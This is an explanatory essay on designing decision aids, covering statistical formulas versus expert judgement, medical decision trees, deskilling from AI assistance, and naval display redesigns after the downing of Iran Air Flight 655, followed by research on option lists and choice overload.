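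Kahneman and Klein identify two situations in which formulas clearly outperform people. The first is when cues are weak, because statistics can find faint regularities and apply them consistently. The second is when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, where people do worse only because their attention occasionally lapses, as it might if they drove airport shuttle trains. A formula has less to add between these extremes, where cues are strong and people have had time to learn them.

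The comparisons between equations and clinicians also begin after someone has collected the data. A fire commander's main skill is noticing facts, such as that a house is too quiet, and a formula can use such a fact only if somebody records it. Evidence that equations combine facts better than clinicians is therefore little help in judging who would notice the facts at a fire.

### A rule for the emergency room

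An accurate statistical formula can still be useless to someone in a hurry. Doctors at a rural hospital in Michigan had to decide whether patients with suspected acute heart disease should go to the coronary care unit or to an ordinary bed with monitoring. Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009) report in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* that the doctors sent about 90% to the unit, but only a quarter of those patients had had a heart attack.

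Researchers offered the doctors the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument. It turns seven facts about a patient's symptoms, history and electrocardiogram (ECG) into a probability of acute heart disease (Hagen, 1997). The doctors received it as a pocket card with about 50 probabilities. McNutt and Selker (1988), in *How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument Reduce Unnecessary Coronary Care Unit Admissions?*, report that it cut coronary care admissions of patients without the disease by 30%. But many doctors disliked the card because it was complicated and they could not see how it worked.

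*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) reports a trial at the hospital in which Green and Mehr gave residents (doctors in training) the cards and took them away in alternate weeks. Over the year, with 89 patients, having the card made no difference. Admissions to the unit had already fallen at least six months earlier, after the residents heard a talk describing the instrument. The odds of admission fell to about a sixth of their previous level, which would take a rate of 90% to about 60%. Learning about the instrument was enough for the residents to match its best accuracy, whether or not they used it.

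They had probably learned which facts mattered and did not need the arithmetic. Green and Mehr therefore built a rule that asked for the facts and left out the arithmetic:

1. Does the ECG show a change in the ST segment, a particular part of the trace? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, use an ordinary monitored bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of five other warning signs, such as a previous heart attack? If so, choose the unit, and otherwise the ordinary bed.

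Suppose a patient's main complaint is chest pain, the ECG is normal and there is no relevant history. The answers to the three questions are no, yes and no, so the patient goes to an ordinary bed. The card gives the same patient a 19% chance of acute heart disease, and the doctor must still decide whether that is high enough for admission. If a patient has an ST change, the doctor needs to ask only the first question.

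*A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) defines a fast-and-frugal tree as a decision tree with one exit for each cue except the last, which has two. Ambulance crews use such a tree, with up to five questions, to sort casualties after a disaster. The first question is whether the person can walk.

The direction of the exits determines which mistakes the tree makes. With three cues in a fixed order, there are four possible trees. If the first two exits both led to the coronary care unit, the tree would miss few heart attacks but fill the unit with people who didn't need it. If both led to the ordinary bed, it would send fewer people to the unit unnecessarily but miss more heart attacks. Green and Mehr's tree has one of each and favours admission to the unit, because that exit comes first. Choosing the exits balances the two kinds of error,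 as does choosing the probability at which the cruiser's commander should fire, but the designer chooses the exits in advance.

In the Michigan hospital, the doctors' decisions were no better than chance. The tree sent a larger share of the patients with heart attacks to the unit than either the doctors or the instrument did, and *Heuristic decision making in medicine* reports that it also sent a smaller share of the patients without heart attacks there. Luan and colleagues also report that the tree was more accurate overall than a regression using eight cues.

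Those results make the doctors look worse than they were. Doctors who admit nine patients in ten regardless will admit about 90% of those with heart attacks and about 90% of those without, which counts as chance performance even if they can tell the two groups apart. They had a reason to admit nearly everyone, because patients can sue a doctor for doing too little but rarely for doing too much. In a survey of more than 800 American specialists at high risk of lawsuits, 93% reported such defensive practices. The tree was also compared with the doctors' performance before the talk, which it beat, but the talk alone brought residents up to the instrument's level. These comparisons all come from a single hospital.

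Another tree helps doctors judge whether a child with pneumonia is likely to have an infection that calls for macrolides, a class of antibiotics. They prescribe one only if the child is over three and has had a fever for more than two days. In a study of 253 children, this rule identified 72% of the infections as high risk, slightly fewer than the 75% identified by a scoring system that required a table. Wegwarth and colleagues explain that a model with many adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in the patients it was built on, which do not recur in the next patients. Simple rules are less prone to this error. For someone in a hurry, being able to remember the rule probably matters more than a difference of three percentage points.

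### Support, improve or replace

Klein holds that software should support the strategy experienced people already use. In *Decision Making in Action* (1993), Rouse and Valusek similarly argue that support systems should let users keep their preferred strategies.

Software designed around its users' strategies would support bad strategies as well as good ones. Dhami examined 342 bail hearings by 116 judges in two London courts and found that a decision tree with three cues predicted the judges' decisions better than a linear model with 25. In one court, the cues were whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, whether a previous court had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had done so. Software designed around this strategy would help judges repeat other people's decisions faster. Klein can reply that his position concerns people whose skill meets the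 two conditions, and that bail judges don't meet the feedback condition because a judge who jails a defendant never finds out how that person would have behaved on bail. This reply is fair, but it means that designers must test the users' strategy before they support it.

Marvin Cohen, a decision researcher who wrote three chapters of the same book, proposes that aids should support "more optimal variants" of the strategies users prefer. A naval crew that explains an aircraft's behaviour by building a story could keep doing so, while the software points out observations the story does not explain. The coronary care tree also fits this description, since it gives doctors a short series of questions and improves which ones they ask and in what order.

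A critic can ask who decides what counts as better. If nobody can identify the best action in a real emergency, the designer's opinion may replace the expert's without improving on it. Cohen rejects the prevailing view of what counts as a biased decision and offers a naturalistic framework for evaluating decisions instead. A more modest reply is that a designer needs only evidence that a particular step tends to fail. The evidence for the coronary care tree was stronger, because later heart attacks showed which patients had needed the unit. Without outcomes to check against, a designer can only hypothesize that a new strategy is an improvement.

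A third group, in the tradition of Meehl, would correct or replace human judgement wherever a model is reliably better. Kahneman leans towards this view, and even Klein accepts it for personal loans, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers. Few borrowers default, which makes defaults hard for people to predict, and lenders have many similar cases to learn from. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas made decisions faster, cheaper and less influenced by gender or race.

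Naturalistic researchers object that few tasks are like lending. An algorithm needs a suitable list of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that will not soon change. For the oil pumping station fire, for example, there was no set of similar cases to draw on. Advocates of algorithms can answer that people also fail in unusual cases, as the skyscraper fire shows, and that an algorithm should be compared with the person who would actually make the decision. They can also keep a person in charge to watch for changed conditions, a safeguard that Kahneman and Klein both consider essential.

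Designers can resolve much of this dispute by considering one task at a time. If users have learned valid cues through practice, it makes sense to support their judgement. If the cues are valid but the users are inexperienced, a tested rule such as a decision tree can give them some of what practice would have taught. If the cues are weak but the cases are plentiful and stable, a formula will usually do better than either judgement or a simple rule. A single job may include all three kinds of task.

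### How aids can remove the practice they depend on

People learn to recognise a situation only by meeting it repeatedly and finding out what happened. Software that takes over the work gives them fewer chances to do either. Suppose a specialist handles 200 cases a month, and a new system deals with all but the hardest 5%. The specialist now sees ten cases a month, and hardly any of them are the typical cases from which people learn the patterns that recognition depends on.

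Advice from software can also hinder learning, even when the person sees every case. Someone who reads the software's answer first may never form their own judgement, and so cannot learn from the outcome whether they would have been right. Their decisions may still look good because the software is usually correct, so the weakness in their judgement becomes visible only when the software is unavailable or wrong.

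Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss of skill at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI that points out possible growths in the bowel, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

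The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the AI, so a change in workload or patients could explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. But the doctors were experienced, so the result is harder to dismiss as a problem for beginners.

Beginners may fail to acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The assistant saved little time, and those with it averaged 50% on a quiz the same day, compared with 67% for those without it. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Polish study, but a quiz that soon measures early learning rather than expertise.

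One way to preserve practice is to have people judge before they see the software's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also judges without seeing the AI's answer, breaks the tie. In simulations using more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection, this procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving the AI's advice to one person.

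The gain came from the roughly 34 in every 100 cases where the AI and the person disagreed. The AI was right in about 21 of these and wrong in about 13. People who received advice accepted it 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, which gives about 17 or 18 correct answers out of 34. Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong, which gives 21. They were worse at resisting the AI's mistakes, but in these disagreements the AI was wrong less often than it was right.

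Berger and colleagues did not measure whether the procedure preserves skill over time. The procedure also depends on people having some skill to begin with. When people were barely better than chance at spotting deceptive hotel reviews, it did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which is feasible for a clinic examining photographs of skin but not for a pilot with five seconds to begin a climb.

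## Displays that help people assess the situation

Software can help experienced people a good deal without recommending anything, by showing them the cues that matter and tracking changes they would otherwise have to remember. The designer has to know which cues those are, but experienced people often can't list them, and specifications usually leave them out.

### From interviews to requirements

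Designers have traditionally begun with a task analysis, which lists the steps of a job and the signs that each step is complete. In a 1993 report for designers, Klein compares this to a recipe. A recipe gives the ingredients and steps, but a beginner also needs to know what the dish looks like when it is ready and what to change if an ingredient is drier than usual. Cognitive task analysis collects this missing knowledge.

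To find out which cues experts use, Klein prefers to interview them about specific incidents, as he did with fire officers. Each incident takes 45 minutes to an hour to cover. People tend to give idealised answers to general questions about their job. Simulated incidents let researchers give experts and novices the same problem, but can include only the cues that the researchers already know about.

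The analysts then pick out the decision points, group similar ones and set aside the trivial ones. For each remaining decision, they record how people make it, which cues people use and what could mislead them. Klein calls the result a decision requirement, and a designer can use it much like a requirement for memory or power.

Klein's colleagues used 17 interviews with officers to identify 14 recurring kinds of decision on AEGIS cruisers, such as working out an aircraft's intent, avoiding escalation and allocating limited resources. Officers had tried to work out intent seven times in five incidents. Klein's colleagues pooled the information used on those seven occasions into a list of 19 items, including an aircraft's range, point of origin, response to warnings, and changes in speed and course.

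The designers then looked for ways to make these items easy to access. In their mock-up, an officer selects an aircraft and calls up a list of its critical features, or a graph of its altitude or range over time. In their example, an Iranian F-4 flies in circles, and the range graph shows that each circle brings it closer. The commander in the real incident had suspected this but had no way to confirm it.

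The list of cues determines what to show, but not how to show it. Klein leaves that to the designer's skill, and suggests collecting earlier solutions in pattern books like those that architects use. The list may also omit useful cues that the old equipment didn't show. In the seven cases, officers had considered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but not whether its rate of climb had suddenly changed. This cue may be no help, or the existing displays may have made it impossible to see. Interviews about past incidents can't settle the question, so the designer may have to add the cue and test it.

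When a system is too new for anyone to have incidents to describe, analysts can instead write out, step by step, how a future user would make a critical decision. A team did this for JSTARS, an American aircraft used to monitor ground forces, and tried to describe how the operator of its self-defence equipment would judge that the aircraft was in danger. They kept finding that the operator would lack the necessary information. The surveillance radars on JSTARS all pointed at the ground, so colleagues at other radar screens could not help as they did on AWACS, an older aircraft used to monitor the sky. Officials had assumed that they would. The operator would also have had to work through menus up to 19 levels deep under extreme time pressure.

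Evaluators can also use a decision requirement as a test. One emergency call-out system listed the organisations it had contacted on one screen and those that had replied on another. To find an organisation that had not replied, the person on duty had to switch between the screens and check every entry. The software would have passed an ordinary acceptance test, because each screen worked as specified. Evaluators who knew what the person on duty had to decide proposed a different test, which measures how long the user takes to notice that a key organisation has not replied.

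### The AWACS redesign

The same report describes an attempt to measure the value of this kind of analysis. On AWACS, weapons directors guide friendly aircraft towards hostile ones and find tankers for aircraft that need fuel. Klein and colleagues chose this job in June 1991 because good simulators were available. They knew nothing about the work and had no reason to think that the existing screens were poor.

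Interviews with weapons directors revealed two judgements that the screens made difficult. When an aircraft was running out of fuel, the director had to find the nearest tanker on a screen crowded with symbols. Directors also had trouble judging the relative speeds of friendly and hostile aircraft as they approached each other. The team redesigned the screens to help with these judgements and with some problems of memory and attention, and had working software by April 1992.

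Seventeen weapons directors, who had 266 to 4,300 hours of experience with the old screens, received four and a half hours of training on the new ones. Each then used the old screens in one simulated session and the new screens in another. An experienced weapons director rated their performance without knowing which screens they had used.

| Measure | Result with the revised screens |
|---|---|
| Overall rating (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Improved from 3.77 to 2.82 |
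| Directors who let at least one hostile strike through | Fell from 12 of 17 to 9 of 17 |
| Hostile strikes completed | Down 20% |
| Average depth of hostile penetration | Down 30% |
| Friendly aircraft lost | Down 15% |
| Refuelling in the air | Up 76% |
| Aircraft returning to base for fuel | Down 18% |

The directors did better on screens they had used for a few hours than on screens they had used for hundreds or thousands of hours, so familiarity can't explain the gain. The largest change was in refuelling, where the interviews had found one of the main difficulties. This makes it more likely that the analysis contributed to the improvement and that the directors were not simply responding to something new.

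Klein gives a significance test only for the overall rating. The fall from 12 directors to 9 could easily be chance. Even if three directors improved and none got worse, three changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in four. The trial also did not include a redesign by a good designer who had done no interviews, so it can't separate the benefit of the analysis from the benefit of careful attention to a crowded screen.

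### A wider map of the work

Cognitive work analysis, a different approach to design, starts with what the work requires, regardless of who or what does it. One of its tools is the decision ladder, which Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1970s after studying power station operators. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) explains how the ladder relates to Klein's model.

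The left side of the ladder covers noticing that something has happened, gathering information and identifying the state of the system. The top covers evaluating options and choosing a goal, and the right side covers planning and carrying out the action. A novice, or an expert with an unfamiliar problem, may have to go through every step. An expert with a familiar problem usually takes a shortcut from the left side to the right. For example, a fire officer who sees a passer-by trying to free the driver of a burning fuel truck expects an explosion, and immediately helps with the rescue and calls for more crews without first evaluating options or choosing a goal.

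A designer who relied only on the recognition-primed model would concentrate on helping people assess the situation and imagine how an action will turn out. The decision ladder also covers comparing options and planning an unfamiliar procedure, which the same users will sometimes need help with. It leaves open whether a person or a machine should do each part, which is useful early in a design. But the ladder doesn't identify the particular cues that a nurse or a naval officer relies on, so Naikar concludes that the two approaches complement each other. Naikar and colleagues have used an adapted form of Klein's incident interviews to fill in decision ladders for military systems.

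### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. A crew member identified it as an F-14 fighter, probably because the ship had picked up a military transponder signal from another aircraft on the ground. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. As it approached, the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain fired two missiles. All 290 people on board died. The ship's recordings showed that the airliner had been climbing throughout.

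According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft. He had known about it for about four minutes and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision.

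The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed. The crew had to read it from a smaller display, where it was a four-digit number among other numbers that did not show whether it was rising or falling. Klein cites estimates that a person had to watch the digits for five to ten seconds to see a trend, while hearing different voices in each ear. The officer advising the captain on air threats had this display directly in front of him, but passed on the report of a descent without checking it.

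The reason the crew reported a descent is still disputed. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people expecting an attack misread the data to fit that expectation. Klein considers this highly speculative and points to the equipment. Someone may have confused the altitude with the range, which was decreasing, or looked up the wrong aircraft. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, presents the latter explanation as fact. The ship first labelled the airliner 4474, and the computer later changed the label to 4131 to match another ship's. By the time the captain asked about 4474, the computer had given that number to an American jet descending far away, over the Gulf of Oman. This would explain why the crew saw a descent, but the official investigators could not reconcile the reports with the recordings, and in 1993 Klein still called the track-number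 explanation speculation.

The explanations call for different remedies. A graph of altitude would have helped someone struggling to read a trend from digits, and might have corrected someone who expected a dive. But if the crew had selected the wrong aircraft, the graph would have shown a convincing dive, so the display would also have needed to show clearly which aircraft the graph tracked.

The correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. In endorsements attached to the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have been decisive, while General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Klein agrees with Crowe because the aircraft kept approaching and did not respond to warnings, and a hostile fighter might also have climbed.

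However, events on the frigate USS *Sides* suggest that the available data could support the right judgement, at least on a ship whose crew noticed that the aircraft was climbing. Cox writes that the frigate's commander also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but saw that it was climbing steadily and giving off no fighter radar signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information than he did.

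Crowe recommended that the Navy examine ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate vital data from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the inquiry would lead to changes in the cruisers' displays.

### How errors shaped the Navy's display

The shooting led the Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers began by measuring how experienced officers performed with existing equipment. Hutchins and colleagues put six pairs of officers, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, through four simulated missions of about 25 minutes. Each mission had 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention, plus others in the background.

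The researchers counted an average of 14 errors (range 9 to 22) that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment. The officers took only about half the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as failing to prepare a defence when an aircraft came within range to fire.

Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the load on memory and attention. Suppose an officer sees an aircraft at 14,000 feet, checks three others, and a minute later finds the first at 10,000 feet. To notice its rapid descent, the officer must remember the earlier altitude and subtract the new one, while doing the same for the other three. A display can calculate these changes for every aircraft without having to infer the pilots' intentions.

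The designers matched parts of the new display to the errors.

| Error with the existing equipment | Part of the new display | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or confusing an aircraft's earlier altitude and range | Track profile | The aircraft's path so far, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
| Failing to take required actions in time | Response manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest point at which each will work |
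| Keeping a first judgement despite new information | Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the judgement, and what it assumes |
| Overlooking an important aircraft | Priority list and alerts | The most urgent aircraft in order, with recent changes |

The track profile plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, and replays its path each time an officer selects it. The officer can tell a steady climb from a dive at a glance. The plot also marks where the aircraft could fire on the ship and where the ship could fire on the aircraft, so the officer doesn't have to recall the ranges. A later version lets the officer switch to the viewpoint of another friendly ship. This would have suited the cruiser that the Iranian F-4s harassed, because the flagship it was protecting might have been the real target.

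The response manager sits under the track profile. It draws each planned action, such as a warning or a measure to confuse incoming missiles, as a bar on a scale of distance. A pointer moves along the scale as the aircraft approaches. The time left for an action is

time left = (current range − range at which the action stops working) / closing speed.

If a warning is useful only until an aircraft is 20 miles away, and the aircraft is now at 35 miles, an officer has two and a half minutes to give it when the aircraft is closing at 6 miles a minute, roughly the airliner's speed, and five minutes when it is closing at 3. The pointer shows the remaining time shrinking, so the officer does not have to do this calculation for every action and every aircraft.

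The basis for assessment supports story building, which officers use when the evidence conflicts. It lists the evidence for and against the view that an aircraft is a threat, what is unknown, and what the officer must assume to accept that view. If the list shows that judging the aircraft a threat depends on assuming it is armed, the commander can send a friendly aircraft to look. Some earlier evidence supports this approach. In a 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts, displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions made the analysts less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed.

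This part of the display can hold only the explanations that its designers anticipated. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, assume a fixed set of possible conclusions about an aircraft (threat, non-threat or unknown), with each piece of data pointing to one of them. The commander facing the F-4s concluded, more usefully, that the pilots meant to harass the ships without attacking. He could not have learned from any of the three labels which actions might provoke them. An evidence list should therefore let the user add an explanation.

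### Information or instructions

The designers preferred "status" displays, which show the situation, to "command" displays, which give an instruction without the reasons. They argued that an officer who sees only an instruction to fire has to work out the reasons before obeying it. In evaluations of earlier versions, officers had asked to see the raw data before deciding to fire, so the display made that data available for any aircraft.

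The response manager combines both approaches by naming an action and showing why it is due. The rest of the display also did more than present information. The software classified aircraft as threats or non-threats and ranked them by urgency, and an officer in a hurry might simply accept the ranking. When Morrison and colleagues tested the display, officers asked to be able to overrule both the priorities and the threat assessments. The researchers noticed that officers often settled one point, such as how urgent an aircraft was, and used it to decide the next. If the software gets the first point wrong and the officer can't change it, all the later decisions may be based on that mistake.

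### The experiment

In the main test of the display, eight expert teams handled simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft to deal with in a short time. Each team completed two missions with its usual equipment and two with the new display added, and the researchers varied the order.

At set points in each mission, the researchers asked the officers which aircraft mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Early and midway through the missions, teams with the new display identified significantly more of the critical aircraft. The display made no real difference late in the missions, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious by then. The early advantage still matters because a commander who recognises a threat sooner has more possible responses and more time to coordinate them.

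Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take defensive actions in time against imminent threats. They did not differ from teams without it in how many aircraft they warned or illuminated with radar, which a pilot may take as a prelude to attack. Morrison and colleagues suggest that commanders with a better picture may reasonably hold back from such provocative actions. That is possible, but it makes the measure hard to use as a test of the display, because more warnings could have counted as better compliance with the rules and fewer as better judgement.

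Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the new display, and they were in 66% of the checks. The commanding officers used it more to follow an aircraft's behaviour, and the tactical action officers more to look up figures. The officers rated its usefulness at almost 6 out of 7. People often rate a new tool generously, so the attention measure is more informative, although we can't tell from it whether the officers were learning something or merely looking.

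The teams' conversations provide better evidence that the display's content made a difference. With the display, team members exchanged less sensor information by voice and asked less often about speed, altitude and electronic signals, all of which it supplied. They asked as often as before about where an aircraft was on the map and how it had responded to a warning, which the version under test did not help with. If the teams had only worked harder because they had new equipment, all these questions should have become less common.

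The researchers lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately. A simple altitude graph might have produced most of the benefit, and the list of evidence might have added little. The teams had the new display alongside their old screens, so the results don't show whether it could replace them. With only eight teams, a few unusual performances could affect the averages. The published statistics on the conversations appear to treat the data as 16 independent comparisons. Results from the same team are likely to resemble each other, so the evidence for the conversation results is probably somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests.

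### The part that officers disliked

The tested version included a panel that compared an aircraft with typical threats and non-threats. Coloured squares showed whether each of eight values, such as the aircraft's electronic signals, fitted the pattern. The designers meant the panel to support feature matching, which officers had used for most of the assessments they described in the naval interviews. But the officers didn't like the panel and didn't use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version.

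The panel was the most literal application of the theory in the display. Its failure suggests that software doesn't necessarily help people with a mental process by carrying it out on the screen. Officers recognise a pattern from how an aircraft is moving, where it came from and what is happening around it. The squares reduced this to separate judgements. Officers rated the track profile highly, which made the pattern easier to see but left the matching to them.

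Still, the panel was useful in a way its designers had not expected. An officer could move the cursor over a square to read the details behind it, such as the type of radar an aircraft was using and the missile that usually went with it. Previously, the officer would have had to ask a specialist. Morrison and colleagues credit this read-out with reducing questions about electronic signals, one of the clearest effects in the experiment. The next version kept such information in a plain summary of each aircraft.

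Other changes also came from watching officers at work. The test version wasn't connected to the ship's map, so an officer might select an aircraft on one screen and then have to find it again on the other. The new version put the map beside the other panels. If the crew of the *Vincennes* did look up the wrong aircraft, this kind of change addresses that error more directly than the altitude graph does.

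### When a display prepares too much

Any useful display selects and processes data, and may remove something an expert needs. Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, reports that some AWACS weapons directors had earlier worked on the ground, marking targets on radar screens with grease pencils. They felt they had understood the situation better then than with computers that labelled the aircraft automatically. This is only their impression, and marking by hand would be impractical with hundreds of targets. But in another study, the most skilled weather forecasters also sometimes plotted data by hand, because the computer's version was too coarse to show subtle local features.

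Experts need to be able to look up raw data when they have a reason to, but showing them all of it at once doesn't ensure that they assess the situation well. In one study, expert meteorologists agreed substantially less about where dangerous downdraughts would occur as the amount and quality of their information increased. In another study, more information did not make forecasts more accurate.

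Klein also cites experiments in which people made worse overall judgements after analysing the elements of a complex problem one by one. This is a reason to be cautious about lists of evidence and to let users ignore them. The Navy's display had the quick visual panels at the top and, underneath, the list of evidence for officers who had a puzzle to solve and time to work on it. Officers rated the list as a substantial help in those conditions, but nobody measured whether it made their judgements more accurate.

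A display that suits one person may deprive a colleague of information. In older helicopters, the navigator could tell what the pilot was doing from the instruments the pilot looked at and the switches the pilot touched. Leon Segal, a former Israeli military helicopter pilot, warned that screens and buttons whose functions change with the selected mode would hide this from the navigator. The drop in conversation among the naval teams probably saved effort, but it may also have deprived officers of information. When one officer asks another for an aircraft's altitude, everyone who hears the answer has a chance to notice if it is wrong.

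## How many options to present, and in what form

A display can leave the choice of action entirely to the user. Most decision-support systems also propose actions, so their designers have to decide how many options to offer and how much of the judging to leave to the user.

Suppose a thunderstorm is growing across a flight's planned route, and a dispatcher must find a way around it. Software can help in at least five ways.

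| Form of help | What the dispatcher must do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended route | Check that it is good enough | The dispatcher accepts a bad route or never thinks of a better one |
| Several routes in ranked order | Check the first and decide whether to read on | The dispatcher stops at the first |
| A shortlist with no ranking | Compare the routes | Comparing takes too long, or the best route isn't on the list |
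| A critique of the dispatcher's own route | Draw a route, then judge the objections | The dispatcher patches a poor route instead of replacing it |
| A signal that the storm needs attention | Work out the problem and find a route | The dispatcher looks but doesn't know what to do |

A single recommendation suits a satisficer, who needs only to check it and stop. But it may also lead the dispatcher to stop assessing the situation. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most medical AI gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. An early recommendation could encourage doctors to stick to a first impression or settle on an answer before considering all the evidence, which are two common causes of diagnostic error. Sokol and colleagues argue this but did not test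 it.

A ranked list may work much like a single recommendation. If a satisficer reads from the top, stops at the first acceptable route, and finds each route acceptable with a probability of 0.8, they will read 1.25 of five routes on average and reach the fifth about once in 600 decisions. Someone who wants the best route from an unranked shortlist has to read all five.

### The time it takes to choose

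In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick measured how quickly people could press the right key when one of up to ten lamps lit. Their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, n:

T = a + b log₂(n + 1).

Here a is the time taken to see the lamp and move the finger, and b is the extra time for each doubling of n + 1. A year later, the American psychologist Ray Hyman showed that predictability also matters. With the same number of lamps, people respond faster on average when one lights much more often than the others.

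Hick's law, which interface designers often cite as a reason to keep menus short, predicts that going from three options to seven adds only 0.15 seconds, given a typical b of 0.15 seconds. The people in Hick's experiment knew which key went with which lamp and didn't have to decide which lamp was best. A dispatcher choosing a route does have to judge the options, and if each takes ten seconds, going from three routes to seven adds 40 seconds.

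Even finding a known item in an unfamiliar list takes longer than Hick's law predicts. *A Predictive Model of Menu Performance* (Cockburn, Gutwin and Greenberg, 2007) treats a newcomer's search time as proportional to menu length, and applies Hick's law only to people who already know where things are. With enough practice, the effect of the number of choices can almost disappear. Mowbray and Rhoades reported in 1959 that after tens of thousands of trials, one person responded as fast with four choices as with two. A panel of familiar emergency controls can therefore be fairly large without slowing its users much. Judging even a short list of unfamiliar plans may take longer than the time available.

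### Can people have too many options?

Longer lists might also make people choose badly or not choose at all, an effect researchers call choice overload. Iyengar and Lepper (2000), in *When Choice is Demotivating*, set up a grocery shop tasting stall with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

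Two meta-analyses of the research that followed seem to contradict each other. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 experimental conditions with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. *Choice Overload: A Conceptual Review and Meta-Analysis* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) combined 99 observations from about 7,200 participants and found a significant effect after accounting for the conditions in each experiment.

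The first result is an average over experiments that varied widely. In some, a larger selection put people off, and in others it helped, particularly when people already knew what they liked. Chernev and colleagues identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- The options are hard to compare, for example because none is clearly best or each has different features.
- The task is difficult, for example because time is short.
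- People are unsure what they want.
- People need to settle on one option and are not just browsing.

The two analyses are compatible if overload appears under these conditions and vanishes or reverses without them. But researchers designed many of the experiments to produce overload in one condition and not in another, so the published record may exaggerate how reliably these conditions predict it.

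Most of these studies measured whether people bought something, how satisfied they were or whether they regretted the choice, so they give little direct evidence about whether a dispatcher will choose a safe route. Two of the four conditions, time pressure and the need to choose, are present in nearly every emergency. Expertise makes overload less likely, since an experienced dispatcher usually knows what a good route must do. A list of seven routes is therefore most likely to overwhelm a novice in a hurry, although novices in a hurry are also the least able to manage without a list.

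### A flawed flight planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when the software's suggestion is poor. Thirty airline pilots rerouted flights around bad weather, each using one of three versions of a planning tool. In the first version, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the software calculated details such as fuel and arrival time. In the second, the pilot could also set limits, such as the amount of turbulence to allow, and ask for a route that met them. The third had both features and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

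The planning software assumed the weather forecast was correct. An experienced pilot allows for a storm growing or moving unexpectedly, and keeps room to turn aside. In one test case, the software's route was poor because of this assumption, although the pilots had the weather information they needed to see the problem.

When the system suggested this route automatically, many pilots accepted it, and they chose it more often than pilots who had to sketch their own. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported a similar effect with airline dispatchers and concluded that an early suggestion can bias how people assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives. If so, being able to draw another route is a weak safeguard, because someone who has misjudged the weather sees no need to draw one.

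Automatic proposals also had advantages. Sketching a route takes work, so pilots with only the sketching tool tended to explore fewer possibilities, and the software could find good routes that they might have missed. The results are a reason to look for forms of help in which the software still searches for options but doesn't replace the user's assessment. The experiment had about ten pilots for each version and only a few cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors would happen in an airline's daily work.

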